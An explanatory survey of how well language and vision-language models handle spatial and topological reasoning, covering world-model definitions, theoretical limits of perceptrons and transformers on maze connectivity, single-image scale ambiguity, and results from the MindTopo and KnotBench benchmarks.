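# Spatial and topological reasoning in large language and vision-language models, and whether world models can improve it

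## What spatial reasoning, topology and world models are

Spatial reasoning is the ability to answer questions, or choose actions, that depend on where things are, how they are shaped and how they connect. Reading a map and untangling a cable both require it. Large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Vision-language models (VLMs), which some papers call multimodal large language models, are language models that also take images as input. Both do much worse on spatial and physical tasks than their results in mathematics and programming would suggest. *Visual Generation Unlocks Human-Like Reasoning through Multimodal World Models* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from this gap. One proposed remedy is to give such a system a world model, which is roughly an internal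 representation of an environment that can predict what will happen there. Two startups that build world models, World Labs and AMI Labs, have each raised about a billion dollars, according to Fortune (2026).

### Metric, viewpoint-dependent and topological relations

A closed loop of rope on a table, with two marks painted on it, illustrates three kinds of spatial property. The straight-line distance between the marks and the angle of the rope at a bend are metric relations, which depend on measured distance, angle or size, and they change when the rope is bent. Whether one mark lies to the left of the other is a viewpoint-dependent relation, because left and right swap for someone who walks round to the far side of the table. If someone tied a knot in the rope before joining its ends, the type of knot is a topological property, meaning one that survives bending and stretching without cutting,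 joining or passing one part through another. It is also the same from either side of the table.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MindTopo*, who use the rope loop as their opening example, state the idea formally. Write X for a structure as it sits in space, and X ≃ X′ when a continuous deformation under those rules turns X into X′. A property Φ, which assigns a value to every structure, is topological if

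X ≃ X′ ⟹ Φ(X) = Φ(X′).

Mathematicians call the permitted deformation an ambient isotopy. "Ambient" refers to the surrounding space, which moves along with the rope, so that no strand can slip through another. Such a deformation preserves topological properties, but two shapes can share a property without being deformable into each other. A knotted loop and a plain ring, for example, each consist of one piece, but neither can be deformed into the other. Because each property captures only part of a structure, a model's success on one guarantees little about the rest. Ge and colleagues therefore test five: continuity, separation, order, enclosure and knots.

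A photograph of a loop of rope shows crossings, but their number changes with the camera angle and when the rope is shaken, so the image does not directly show the knot type. A loop that looks badly tangled may be a plain ring. Similarly, a gap just wide enough for a sheep hardly changes any measurement of a long fence, but it determines whether the flock is enclosed. A system can therefore estimate lengths well and still give the wrong answer about what is inside what.

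Topology seems to come early in human spatial understanding. Ge and colleagues draw on the psychologist Jean Piaget, who held that children grasp topological relations before distances and perspective, and on studies of adult vision that suggest a similar order. Knots may be an exception. Ge and colleagues also cite Croom and Firestone, who found that people are far worse at reasoning about knots than at perceiving them.

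### How a grid or a picture reaches the model

An LLM receives text as one long sequence, not as a page with a layout. Software called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or short runs of characters. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers, and then processes the sequence of vectors.

Suppose someone types in a maze ten cells wide, row by row, with # for a wall and a full stop for floor. Neighbours in the same row are side by side in the text, but a cell and the one directly beneath it are eleven characters apart, counting the line break. Nothing in the input marks them as touching, so the network has to work that out by keeping track of columns. Tokenizers make this harder because they merge common runs of characters. Four wall cells may become one token, and a wall and the floor beside it another, so token boundaries fall in different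 columns on different rows. The distance between a cell and the one beneath it is then no longer a fixed number of tokens. Writing the grid with separators can prevent some of the merging, though only experiments can show how much this reduces a model's error.

An image goes through more steps than text before a VLM's language model can process it. Software divides the image into small square patches, often 14 or 16 pixels on a side. A vision encoder, usually a network already trained on images, turns the patches into vectors. A much smaller network, the projector, converts these into the kind of vectors that the language model uses for words, and the language model processes them in one sequence with the text of the question. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, sums up the approach as "let's just tokenize the world" in a published conversation with the technologist James Manyika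 (LeCun and Manyika (2026), in *Learning Abstractions*).

An error about a picture can start at any of these stages. The encoder may lose a hairline gap in a fence, the projector may blur what the encoder kept, or the language model may have the right information and fail to use it. Wu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the last stage, arguing that reasoning stays mostly linguistic once pictures have become word-like vectors. A typical VLM writes its chain of thought, the intermediate text before an answer, only in words. Newer "unified" models such as BAGEL can generate images as well as text, so in principle they can draw an intermediate step.

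Research on where such errors start and whether training removes them often uses three techniques. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input) to test whether they contain a given piece of information. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a narrower set of data. In reinforcement learning, a person or a program scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely.

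### What "world model" means

The technical meaning of "world model" comes from a loop that reinforcement-learning textbooks have used for decades. World Labs' *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026) starts from the same loop. An agent, which may be a person, a robot or a program, takes an action. The action changes the state of the world, which is the complete description of every object, including its position, velocity and other properties. The agent receives only an observation, a partial view of the state such as a camera image, and uses it to choose its next action. In the rope example, the state is the rope's full path through space, including which strand lies on top at each crossing. A photograph is an observation, and lifting one strand over another is an action.

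Within this loop, LeCun defines a world model as one that predicts the state at time t + 1 from the state at time t and an action the agent imagines taking. Much of the literature also counts systems that predict what a different camera would show, so a slightly wider definition is more useful, in which a world model represents the state of an environment and predicts what will be seen or happen after an action or a change of viewpoint.

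Wu and colleagues treat those two halves as separate abilities. World reconstruction infers a whole scene from a few partial views, so the model can produce a novel view, an image of the unchanged scene from a new camera position. World simulation predicts the next observation from earlier observations and actions. Deciding whether a photographed rope is knotted may require reconstruction if part of a strand is hidden. Predicting which rings of a chain come free after someone cuts one of them requires simulation.

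Repeated simulation yields a rollout, a sequence of states or frames that a model predicts (or an agent produces) step by step. A rollout can reach the correct final state through impossible steps. For example, a generated video might end with two ropes apart, although one passed through the other a few frames earlier. Process validity is the requirement that every step be legal, as well as the final state. This matters for topological questions because the illegal moves are exactly the ones that can change the answer.

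World Labs sorts world models by what they output. A renderer outputs observations, which are pixels for people to look at. Google's Genie 3, which generates an explorable scene frame by frame, is a renderer, and so are ordinary video generators. These models have no explicit three-dimensional structure, so a city that looks flawless from a drone may become inconsistent when the viewer tries to drive through it. A simulator outputs state, which is geometry and physics that people can inspect and other programs can compute on. A planner outputs actions, as the vision-language-action models that control robots do. World Labs considers simulators the most consequential of the three. The company has an interest in that ranking because its own system, Marble, generates three-dimensional scenes, but its reasoning is sensible. Renderers are trained to produce visually plausible images, which are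 a poor basis for designing a building or training a robot.

The two schemes draw their categories differently and use "simulation" in different senses. An interactive video generator that predicts the next frame after a key press performs world *simulation* in the sense of Wu and colleagues, but World Labs classes it as a *renderer*, not a simulator. The distinction matters in practice because a program can check an explicit state for a broken wall or a strand on the wrong side, whereas with a video someone first has to work out the state from the pixels.

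A language or vision-language model can also do world modelling itself, without a separate program. Wu and colleagues distinguish implicit, verbal and visual forms. Implicit world modelling takes place in the network's activations and leaves no visible trace. In the verbal form, the model writes out the state as text, such as coordinates or a symbolic grid, and in the visual form it generates images. An explicit record of where objects are, whether the model writes it or receives it, is also called a cognitive map.

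### Whether language alone is enough

Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who founded World Labs in 2024, calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" in her essay *From Words to Worlds* (2025). Her argument, as World Labs later put it, is that language models learn the statistical structure of text, while the physical world requires the structure of space and time, such as how light falls on a surface and how objects respond to force. In a passage quoted in the University of Virginia's *Spatial Intelligence*, Li also wrote that the best multimodal models rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size, and that they cannot navigate mazes. The remark about mazes is already out of date for at least one model. In tests that Ge and colleagues published in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 71% of questions about which points in a flat maze connect,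 against 4% for random guessing. Eleven of the other twelve models stayed below 11%.

LeCun left Meta and launched AMI Labs in March 2026. In a lecture quoted by Fortune, he said present systems are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". In LeCun and Manyika, he argues that a language model can assign a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is finite, but nobody knows how to compute such a distribution over all possible next frames of a video, and most of the detail in a frame is unpredictable. He concludes that a system should learn an abstract representation that drops the unpredictable detail, and predict within that representation. He calls this design a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An agent with such a model could search for a sequence of actions whose predicted result matches its goal. In his view, a pure LLM does no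 such search, though he grants that systems that generate many candidate answers and score them do a version of it.

This objection is broader than "language is not enough" because it also covers models that generate video pixel by pixel. Knot type would be a good example of the abstraction LeCun wants, since it ignores lengths and angles and keeps only what pulling cannot change. His argument does not establish whether a network trained this way would retain knot type or discard it with the noise.

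LeCun also compares amounts of data. According to The Decoder, he says a child has taken in about 10^14 bytes through the eyes by the age of four, roughly as much as the text that trains the largest language models. The comparison is loose. At the rate The Decoder gives for the optic nerve, 20 megabytes per second, 10^14 bytes would take only about two months, so one of the figures must be wrong. Successive moments of vision also repeat each other far more than successive sentences do.

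Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, takes the opposite view. In a passage quoted by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2025) in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, he argues that text is a projection of the world, and that a network that learns to predict text accurately ends up with a compressed, usable representation of the world behind it. The best-known evidence comes from the board game Othello, and Mitchell (2025) describes it in *LLMs and World Models, Part 2*. Kenneth Li and others trained a small network on 20 million games, each given only as a string of moves such as E3, D3, C5. They then trained 64 linear probes, one per square, to read off whether the square was black, white or empty, and the probes did poorly. Neel Nanda and collaborators changed the labels to "mine", "yours" and "empty", and the accuracy reached 99.5%. When they altered the activations that encoded the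 board, the network's choice of legal moves changed to match, so the network was using that information to choose its moves.

Something like a spatial state can thus form from a sequence alone. Student researchers later found that the network computes it with a large collection of local rules, for example that B4 is empty if its token has not appeared before A4. Mitchell doubts that such rules would carry over to a 10-by-10 board. The result also comes from one small game and 20 million examples of it, so it is weak evidence for claims about general language models and unfamiliar rooms.

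More broadly, Mitchell objects to the term itself, which she describes as a buzzword without a single agreed definition. According to 蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, she said that "world model" had come to mean whatever current AI lacks, and worried that the field would use it to gloss over every remaining gap between today's systems and general intelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has a different complaint. He told IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI* that AI has used world models since the 1950s. Despite her criticism of the term, Mitchell told the writer Benjamin Riley in March 2026 that coping with novelty takes something like a world model, or a collection of them, and that she did not think language models had that capacity yet (Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*).

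She suggests asking which questions a given model can answer and how much work it takes to get the answers. She borrows a scale from Jacob Andreas of MIT, whose example is the solar system. The lowest level is a look-up table of memorized answers. A map can show which planet is closest to the Sun, but predicting where the planets will be tomorrow requires an orrery, a mechanical model with moving parts. Working out what would happen if the Sun were heavier requires a simulator that includes gravity. The same scale works for the rope. A look-up table covers the loops in its list. A faithful record of the crossings is enough in principle to determine whether a new loop is knotted. Predicting what happens when someone pulls on a particular strand requires a model of how the rope moves.

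## What theory says about connectivity and about single images

A complete map of a maze contains enough information to determine whether two cells connect, but finding the answer takes computation. Theorists have studied how much computation it takes since the 1960s, and some of their results apply to the networks behind today's language models. By contrast, a single photograph doesn't contain enough information to answer some questions about size and distance.

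### Connectedness and the perceptron

A perceptron, an early kind of neural network, computes simple features of a picture, adds them up with weights, and outputs yes if the total passes a threshold. The textbook chapter *Minsky and Papert's Analysis* defines a perceptron's order as the largest number of pixels that any one feature depends on. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that no perceptron of fixed order can decide, for pictures of every size, whether a figure is all in one piece.

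The proof is short for perceptrons whose features each cover only a small patch. Draw three long horizontal bars, one above another. At the left end, a short vertical stroke joins the middle bar to either the top bar or the bottom one, and a second stroke does the same at the right end. The figure is in one piece only if one stroke goes up and the other goes down. If both go up, the bottom bar is on its own. No patch covers both ends, so the perceptron's total is M + L + R, where M comes from the middle, L from the left end and R from the right end. To be correct, the perceptron needs

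M + L(up) + R(down) and M + L(down) + R(up) both above the threshold, and

M + L(up) + R(up) and M + L(down) + R(down) both at or below it.

The two totals in the upper line have the same sum as the two in the lower line, so no weights can satisfy both lines. *Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns*, an early paper on the problem, contrasts this with recognizing a line drawing. A line drawing has no interior points, and checking small neighbourhoods is enough to confirm this.

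Doroudi, in *What Perceptrons Might Tell Us About Our Own Abilities*, notes that perceptrons can detect connectedness if the figure is certain to have no holes, an exception that surprised Minsky and Papert. Perceptrons can do this because the number of filled pixels, minus the number of pairs of filled pixels that share a side, plus the number of completely filled two-by-two blocks, equals the number of pieces minus the number of holes. Without holes, the result is the number of pieces, and each feature in the count needs at most four pixels.

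The theorem applies only to networks with one layer of features and a threshold, whereas current models have dozens of layers. Deeper networks still face a milder form of the same difficulty, because no small part of a maze shows whether its two ends connect.

### What a fixed number of layers can compute

Current LLMs are transformers, networks made of a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates each token's vector with a weighted mixture of the other tokens' vectors. Theorists analyse a maze as a graph, with a vertex for each open cell and an edge between any two open cells that touch. The connectivity problem, also called reachability, is to decide whether a path connects two given vertices.

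Earlier work, summarized and extended in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025), proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of AND, OR, NOT and majority-vote gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with the length of the input. The limit also applies to wider transformers, as long as their width grows at most polynomially.

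Nobody has proved that connectivity lies outside TC⁰, but there is indirect reason to believe it. In a maze every edge runs both ways, and connectivity on such graphs is complete for the class L, the problems that a program can solve with working memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. "Complete" means that a method for connectivity can be converted, with little extra computation, into a method for any other problem in L. If TC⁰ contained connectivity, it would therefore contain all of L, and most complexity theorists expect that it does not. *Let Me Think!* (2025) states the usual form of this conjecture, L ⊄ TC⁰, and presents its evidence for a limit on transformers as conditional on it. *What Structural Inductive Bias Helps Transformers Reason Over Knowledge Graphs?* (2026) instead credits earlier work with a direct lower bound, but the conditional statement is safer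 to rely on. *Near-optimal small-depth lower bounds for small distance connectivity* (2015) proves unconditional lower bounds for short-distance connectivity, but they apply to ordinary Boolean circuits, which lack majority gates and are weaker than transformers.

None of the many complexity theory results of 2026, most of them from AI systems, appears to have settled the conjecture. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, lists 40 families of results in theoretical computer science that OpenAI released in October. None of its headings concerns a separation of TC⁰ from a larger class. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) singles out the result that L = RL = BPL, which means that random choices add nothing to what a program can do in logarithmic memory. In November, *NL = UL* (Hoza, 2026) equated two other classes, one of which, NL, is the class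 for which connectivity on one-way graphs is complete. All of these classes contain TC⁰, so the equalities leave open whether TC⁰ is smaller than any of them.

On 24 November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of a separation, VP ≠ VNP. The separation concerns circuits that only add and multiply, which may be much weaker than ordinary circuits. Fortnow's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, concludes that the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional complexity classes. P versus NP was still open on 3 December, according to the same blog's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). Even a proof that P ≠ NP would not by itself settle whether TC⁰ contains L.

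### How the required depth grows

The conjecture concerns graphs of unlimited size, but real mazes are finite, so in practice it is more useful to ask how many layers a model needs for a maze of a given size.

Two methods can check whether cell 1 connects to cell 8 in a corridor of eight cells numbered in order. The first starts at cell 1 and adds the next touching cell at each step, which takes seven steps. The second works on all pairs of cells at once, starting from a table of the pairs that touch. In each round, it marks cells i and j as connected if both are already marked as connected to some cell k, so the distance it covers doubles.

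| Rounds completed | Cells found from cell 1, one cell per step | Cells found from cell 1, doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1–2 |
| 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 |
| 2 | 1–3 | 1–5 |
| 3 | 1–4 | 1–8 |
| 7 | 1–8 | 1–8 |

In the third round, cell 5 links cell 1 to cell 8, because the table already connects it to both. For a corridor of 1,000 cells, the two methods need 999 steps and 10 rounds respectively.

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can carry out the doubling method, using two layers per round. Their construction needs 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n vertices. With 32 layers, as in some of the smaller language models, it handles up to 128 vertices, roughly a maze of 11 by 11 cells. With 80 layers, it handles up to about 2.1 billion. The construction also needs a separate blank token for every triple (i, k, j), or about 2.1 million tokens for 128 vertices. The proof shows that suitable weights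 exist but does not guarantee that training will find them.

Under a different assumption, the number of layers cannot grow much more slowly than this. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) considers graphs whose connected parts have diameter at most D, where the diameter is the length of the longest shortest path between two connected vertices. If the network's total width stays well below D, the depth must grow at least in proportion to log D. The proof assumes a conjecture that parallel computers need many rounds of communication to tell one long ring from two rings of half the length. Every vertex has exactly two neighbours in both cases, so local evidence can't distinguish them, much as with the three bars.

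Merrill and Sabharwal also tested whether trained networks follow the logarithmic pattern, though on a different task. They trained transformers of 6 to 24 layers to keep track of five objects as they were repeatedly shuffled. Doubling the sequence length a network could handle took about 4.8 more layers, close to what their theory predicts for that task.

### What written steps add

These limits apply to a single pass through the network. A model that writes a chain of thought makes a new pass for every token and can read its earlier tokens, so its computation gets longer as it writes. But Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a fixed-depth transformer that writes only about log n steps for an input of length n still cannot solve anything outside TC⁰.

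A transformer needs very little depth if it can write out more steps. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (Ma and Sojoudi, 2026) shows how two layers can carry out depth-first search, which follows one branch until it ends and then goes back to try another. At each step the model writes the next vertex. The first layer copies information from each token to the one after it, so the token for the end of an edge also carries the edge's start. The second layer can then match edges against the current vertex and the vertices already in the text. If no unvisited neighbour remains, the model writes the previous vertex on the branch and continues from there. In the eight-cell corridor this takes seven written moves. In a maze of 121 cells with many dead ends it could take up to 240, because the search may go along each passage twice.

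Ma and Sojoudi proved that a single layer doing this on dense graphs needs a size (heads × width × precision) that grows with the square of the number of vertices N, whereas the size of their two-layer version grows only as N log N. With k ≥ 3 layers, the model can also look ahead 1 + 2^(k−3) edges before each move, or 129 edges with ten layers. None of these results depends on an unproved conjecture, and the proofs have machine-checked versions.

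The number of reasoning steps a transformer must write out to decide connectivity depends on how one idealizes attention. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) assumes that each attention head reads exactly one position. For some graphs, the chain of thought must then have a length at least proportional to the number of edges times the logarithm of the number of vertices, and breadth-first search achieves this. These hard graphs have two parallel lanes, and a row of bits determines the path: it stays in its lane at each 0 and crosses over at each 1. The path ends in the lane where it began exactly when the number of 1s is even, so changing any single bit reverses the answer, and a model that skips part of the graph can do no better than guess.

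### What training finds

A network that could in principle solve connectivity may instead learn a method that fails on some graphs. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, trained two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices. The networks almost always marked every pair of vertices correctly as connected or not on new random graphs of the same kind, but almost never did so on graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices. Adding layers did not improve the results on the chains.

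Lack of capacity does not explain this. For a simplified transformer with L layers and non-negative weights, Ye and colleagues proved that the largest graph diameter it can handle perfectly is 3^L. The distance triples in each layer rather than doubling, because attention can link two vertices whose known neighbourhoods overlap and then copy one vertex's whole neighbourhood to the other. Two layers reach a distance of 9, which is the distance between the ends of a ten-vertex chain.

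The networks had instead learned to call two vertices connected if both have many neighbours. This shortcut works on typical random graphs but would be nearly useless in a maze, where a corridor cell has two neighbours whether or not the corridor leads anywhere. Ye and colleagues traced the shortcut to training graphs with paths too long for the network. When they trained only on graphs within its capacity, the networks learned the real algorithm. For search with written steps, Ma and Sojoudi similarly proved that training on suitably chosen examples leads a two-layer transformer to learn a search procedure that works on unseen graphs.

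So the theorems on depth cannot explain a particular model's score on a maze test. They assume the network already has the graph in usable form, whereas a VLM must first work out from pixels which cells are directly connected. They also do not apply to a model that can run code, because breadth-first search takes a few lines of Python and solves any maze the model has copied correctly.

### What one picture cannot determine

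The usual idealization of a camera is a pinhole, a single point through which light passes on its way to a flat sensor. By similar triangles, an object of height H at distance Z produces an image of height

h = f × H ÷ Z,

where f is the focal length, the distance from the pinhole to the sensor. Take f = 50 mm. A person 1.8 m tall who stands 4 m away produces an image 22.5 mm high. A statue 3.6 m tall at a distance of 8 m also produces an image 22.5 mm high. In general, doubling both H and Z leaves h unchanged.

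The same is true of whole scenes. A point X metres to the side of the camera's axis, Y metres above it and Z metres in front lands on the sensor at (fX/Z, fY/Z). If every length in a room doubles, including the distance to the camera, the factor of two cancels at every point and the picture stays the same. So no person or program can tell from the image alone whether it shows a room or an exact half-size model of one.

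This ambiguity affects only absolute sizes and distances, because a scaled copy of a room has the same angles, proportions and topology as the original. But a photograph loses more than scale, since any visible point could be nearer or further along its line of sight without moving in the picture. Two ropes that cross in a photograph may be touching or a metre apart. The size of such gaps does not affect a knot's type, as long as the photograph shows which strand is on top at every crossing.

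People can often judge distance in a photograph because they know how large things usually are. Suppose a door is 2 m tall and its image is 400 pixels high. If the focal length is equivalent to 1,000 pixels, the door is 1,000 × 2 ÷ 400 = 5 m away. If the focal length is 2,000 pixels, the door is 10 m away. The estimate thus depends on knowing the door's size and the focal length, and resizing an image changes its focal length in pixels. A VLM that receives a resized picture without camera data has to guess both from patterns in its training data. It may guess well in ordinary rooms and badly in a miniature village, where doors are much smaller than usual.

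A second photograph helps if the distance the camera moved has been measured. When the camera moves sideways by a distance b, the image of a point shifts by f × b ÷ Z, where f is the focal length and Z is the point's depth. With a 50 mm focal length and a movement of 10 cm, the person at 4 m shifts by 1.25 mm and the statue at 8 m by 0.625 mm, which tells them apart. Without the measurement, the ambiguity remains, because doubling both the size of the room and the camera's movement gives the same two pictures. Video has the same problem if the camera's motion wasn't recorded.

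Longer chains of thought can overcome the limit on connectivity, but they do not help recover absolute scale from a single image, because the image does not contain it. A tool helps only if it supplies the scale, as a depth sensor or a tape measure does. A world model that generates a new view from one photograph measures nothing in the scene, so any absolute scale in that view comes from the model's training data.

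## Benchmark tests of topology

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers, which lets researchers compare models on equal terms. Topology suits benchmarks because a program can often compute the answers exactly. For example, a program that draws a maze can also determine which of its cells connect. Four benchmarks from late 2025 and 2026 test how well models answer questions that depend mainly on connection, enclosure, order or knotting.

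### Mazes, fences and other puzzles

MindTopo, by Ge and colleagues, is the broadest of the four and tests the five topological properties introduced earlier. In the late 2026 version of the paper, its main set contains 3,900 instances of 13 task types, with 150 Easy and 150 Hard instances of each type. Eight types are reasoning questions, in which the model sees one or more pictures and gives a single answer. The other five are planning tasks, small games in which the model chooses a move, receives a picture of the new position, and continues until it reaches the goal or runs out of moves. The software blocks illegal moves, so a model cannot free a rope by pulling it straight through its neighbour, according to Microsoft Research's *MindTopo reveals VLMs’ spatial reasoning abilities*. A blocked move still uses up a turn, and by default the model receives the same picture again without an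 error message.

The table shows how the strongest model in the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, did on each task. Scores are percentages, rounded to whole numbers.

| Property | Task | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Astra, Easy | GPT-6 Astra, Hard | People, Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 2D Maze | Find which marked points connect, or which wall to remove to connect two | 99 | 42 | 98 |
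| Continuity | 3D Maze | Do the same with the rooms and doors of a furnished house | 87 | 76 | 95 |
| Continuity | Pipe (planning) | Turn pipe pieces until all of them connect to the source | 99 | 10 | 100 |
| Separation | Assembly | Pick the two part-built pieces that make up a given piece of furniture | 75 | 67 | 83 |
| Separation | One Stroke (planning) | Draw one line that separates the colours on a grid | 95 | 46 | 100 |
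| Order | Bead | Read the colours along a tangled string, or compare two strings | 52 | 55 | 93 |
| Order | Origami Point | Follow dots on a sheet of paper while it folds | 83 | 55 | 96 |
| Order | Swap (planning) | Rearrange lettered blocks using one empty cell | 100 | 3 | 100 |
| Enclosure | Sheep | Work out which sheep the fences hold in | 59 | 11 | 96 |
| Enclosure | Hole | Count the holes that go right through a board | 67 | 0 | 100 |
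| Enclosure | Chat Noir (planning) | Block cells until a moving cat cannot escape | 97 | 7 | 99 |
| Knots | Knots | Identify knots and links in a picture of ropes | 89 | 35 | 92 |
| Knots | Untangle (planning) | Move rope ends until no ropes cross | 18 | 23 | 100 |

The averages mix topology with other spatial skills because some of these tasks are not strictly topological. In Hard Assembly questions, each wrong option differs from the right one only in the shape of a single part, which is a metric difference. Untangle counts the crossings visible from above, a number that depends on the viewpoint.

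On the Easy level, GPT-6 Astra averaged 76.33% on reasoning and 81.87% on planning, compared with 94.23% and 99.87% for people. On the Hard level, its averages fell to about 43% on reasoning and 17.73% on planning.

The human scores come from five professional annotators who worked on an earlier release of the benchmark, with one person answering each question. For 11 of the 13 tasks, the Easy level consists of that release's most difficult questions, so comparing human and model scores there is reasonable. Ge and colleagues report no human scores for the Hard level, but the earlier scores are a partial substitute for Sheep, Hole and Untangle, whose Hard versions reuse difficulty settings from the earlier release. On those settings, the annotators scored between 96% and 100%, while GPT-6 Astra now scores 11%, 0% and 23%, respectively.

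Across both levels, GPT-6 Astra scored 59.54% on reasoning and 49.80% on planning. GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model released earlier the same year, scored 24.29% and 19.80%. Claude-Haiku-5.5, Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.5 each scored between 18% and 20% on reasoning and at most 8% on planning. The six open-weight models did no better than random guessing, which scores 7.93% on reasoning and 0.53% on planning.

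A jump of that size need not mean an equally large jump in skill, because MindTopo gives no partial credit. Suppose a model has to list which of twelve sheep can escape. If it judges each sheep correctly 90% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it gets the whole list right only 28% of the time. At 98% per sheep, the figure is 78%. A fairly small gain in reliability on each part of a picture can thus raise the score a lot, and for the same reason scores fall sharply when the pictures become more crowded.

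The scores also depend heavily on how hard the generated puzzles are. Ge and colleagues ran 11 of the models, though not GPT-6 Astra, on 8,780 more puzzles that are generally easier. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 73.39% on reasoning there, three times its score on the main set, and 59.77% on planning. People scored 96.54% on reasoning and 99.87% on planning.

In the 2D Maze task, easy mazes are six cells wide and hard ones are 12, 18 or 24. In the largest, every route that matters to the answer has at least 110 moves and 30 turns. GPT-6 Astra fell from 99% on easy mazes to 42% on hard ones, and GPT-5.6-Sol fell from 60% to 6%. The theory of connectivity predicts a drop, since longer routes require more computation. But larger mazes probably also have finer details for the vision encoder to keep, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

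For weak models, the difference in scores between levels can come entirely from the answer format. Gemini-3.1-Pro scored 0% on the Easy Bead questions and 12% on the Hard ones. Almost every Easy question asks for the full sequence of colours, while 72 of the 150 Hard questions offer four possible relations between two strings, each of which is correct 18 times. A model that always gave the same relation would get 18 of the 150 Hard questions right, which is also 12%.

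Ge and colleagues conclude that models plan worse than they reason, because all 13 models had lower planning averages on the main set. On Easy instances, however, the two strongest models did better at planning, GPT-6 Astra by about 5.5 percentage points and GPT-5.6-Sol by about 4.5. Their planning averages fell sharply on the Hard level, where the games are much longer. An Easy game of Swap takes 11 to 18 moves, and any block may jump into the empty cell. A Hard game takes 40 to 44 moves, and only blocks in the same row or column as the empty cell may move. GPT-6 Astra won every Easy game of Swap but only 3% of the Hard ones. The reasoning questions and the games also use different scenes, so the scores cannot show that a model recognized a relation in a particular picture and then failed to act on it.

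### Knot diagrams

Mathematicians usually study a knot through a diagram, a flat drawing of a closed loop that shows which strand is on top wherever two strands cross. The trefoil, the simplest knot other than a plain ring, can be drawn with three crossings, but it can also be drawn with five or twenty.

In the 1920s Kurt Reidemeister proved that two diagrams show the same knot exactly when a finite series of three kinds of local change turns one into the other. These are now called Reidemeister moves:

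- The first move puts a small twist into a strand or takes one out, which changes the number of crossings by one.
- The second move slides one strand over another or pulls it back, which changes the number by two.
- The third move slides a strand past a place where two other strands cross, and leaves the number as it was.

One use of the second move turns the three-crossing trefoil into a five-crossing drawing of it.

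The theorem gives no quick way to show that two diagrams show different knots, because failing to find a series of moves between them doesn't prove that none exists. Mathematicians instead use invariants, which are properties that none of the three moves can change. A simple one is whether the unbroken strands of a diagram can be coloured with three colours, using all three, so that the strands meeting at each crossing are either all the same colour or all different. The trefoil has three strands, which can each take a different colour, while a plain ring has only one strand and so can have only one colour. The trefoil therefore can't be turned into a ring without cutting it.

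A mutant pair is two distinct knots that share most of the classical invariants. The smallest such pair is K11n34 and K11n42, two eleven-crossing knots with the same Jones polynomial, Alexander polynomial, signature and determinant. A model that had only memorized invariants from textbooks could not tell them apart.

Liu and Liu (2026), in *The Gordian Knot for VLMs*, built the benchmark KnotBench on this theory and published it in May. They started from 1,951 knots, repeatedly applied random sequences of 80 to 160 steps, almost all of them Reidemeister moves, and drew the results to produce 858,318 pictures. Because the moves preserve the knot, they know which knot each picture shows. The test has 2,000 questions in 14 tasks, including some with mutant pairs.

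Five of the tasks come in two versions, one with pictures and one with text. The text is a planar diagram code, which lists four numbers for every crossing. To write it for the trefoil, number the six stretches of rope between crossings from 1 to 6 in order along the loop. One version of the code is then

(1, 4, 2, 5), (3, 6, 4, 1), (5, 2, 6, 3).

At the first crossing, the lower strand comes in as stretch 1 and leaves as stretch 2, while stretches 4 and 5 form the upper strand. A reader who follows the loop through the whole code passes under, over, under, over, under and over. The code therefore contains all the crossing information in the picture, and a model can use it without vision. If a model succeeds with the code but fails with the picture, it probably has trouble extracting the structure from the image.

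Liu and Liu tested Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5, each with and without an extended chain of thought, and allowed up to 64,000 tokens of output. Overall accuracy was between 43% and 55% on a test of mostly yes-or-no questions. In 15 of the 56 combinations of model and task, the score was no better than guessing.

The contrast between codes and pictures was clearest in a task where models had to identify which move turns one diagram into another. There are six possible answers: the first move in either direction, the second in either direction, the third, or no single move. GPT-5 with thinking got 88% right when the diagrams were given as codes, but no model reached 35% when they were given as pictures. Random guessing would get 17%. Without thinking, GPT-5 answered "third move" on most questions.

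Liu and Liu give two explanations for these results that do not fit together well. When presenting the results, they say the bottleneck is extracting structure from pixels. In their discussion, they suggest that models lack an internal simulator for imagining a move and checking the outcome. The 88% score supports the first explanation, since GPT-5 could do the task once it had the structure.

Counting crossings, a much simpler method, would also produce that pattern. The number of crossings changes by one under the first move, by two under the second, and not at all under the third. A model that only counted the crossings in both codes, and always assumed that some move connected them, would identify every move correctly. If the six answers are equally common, it would score at least 83%. All four configurations scored 96% or more when asked whether two codes had the same number of crossings,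 but they counted the crossings in a drawing correctly only 8% to 14% of the time. On drawings, they did well at eight crossings and no better than chance at twenty. So the gap between codes and pictures may largely reflect how well the models count crossings in each, and the 88% is weak evidence that GPT-5 can simulate a move at all.

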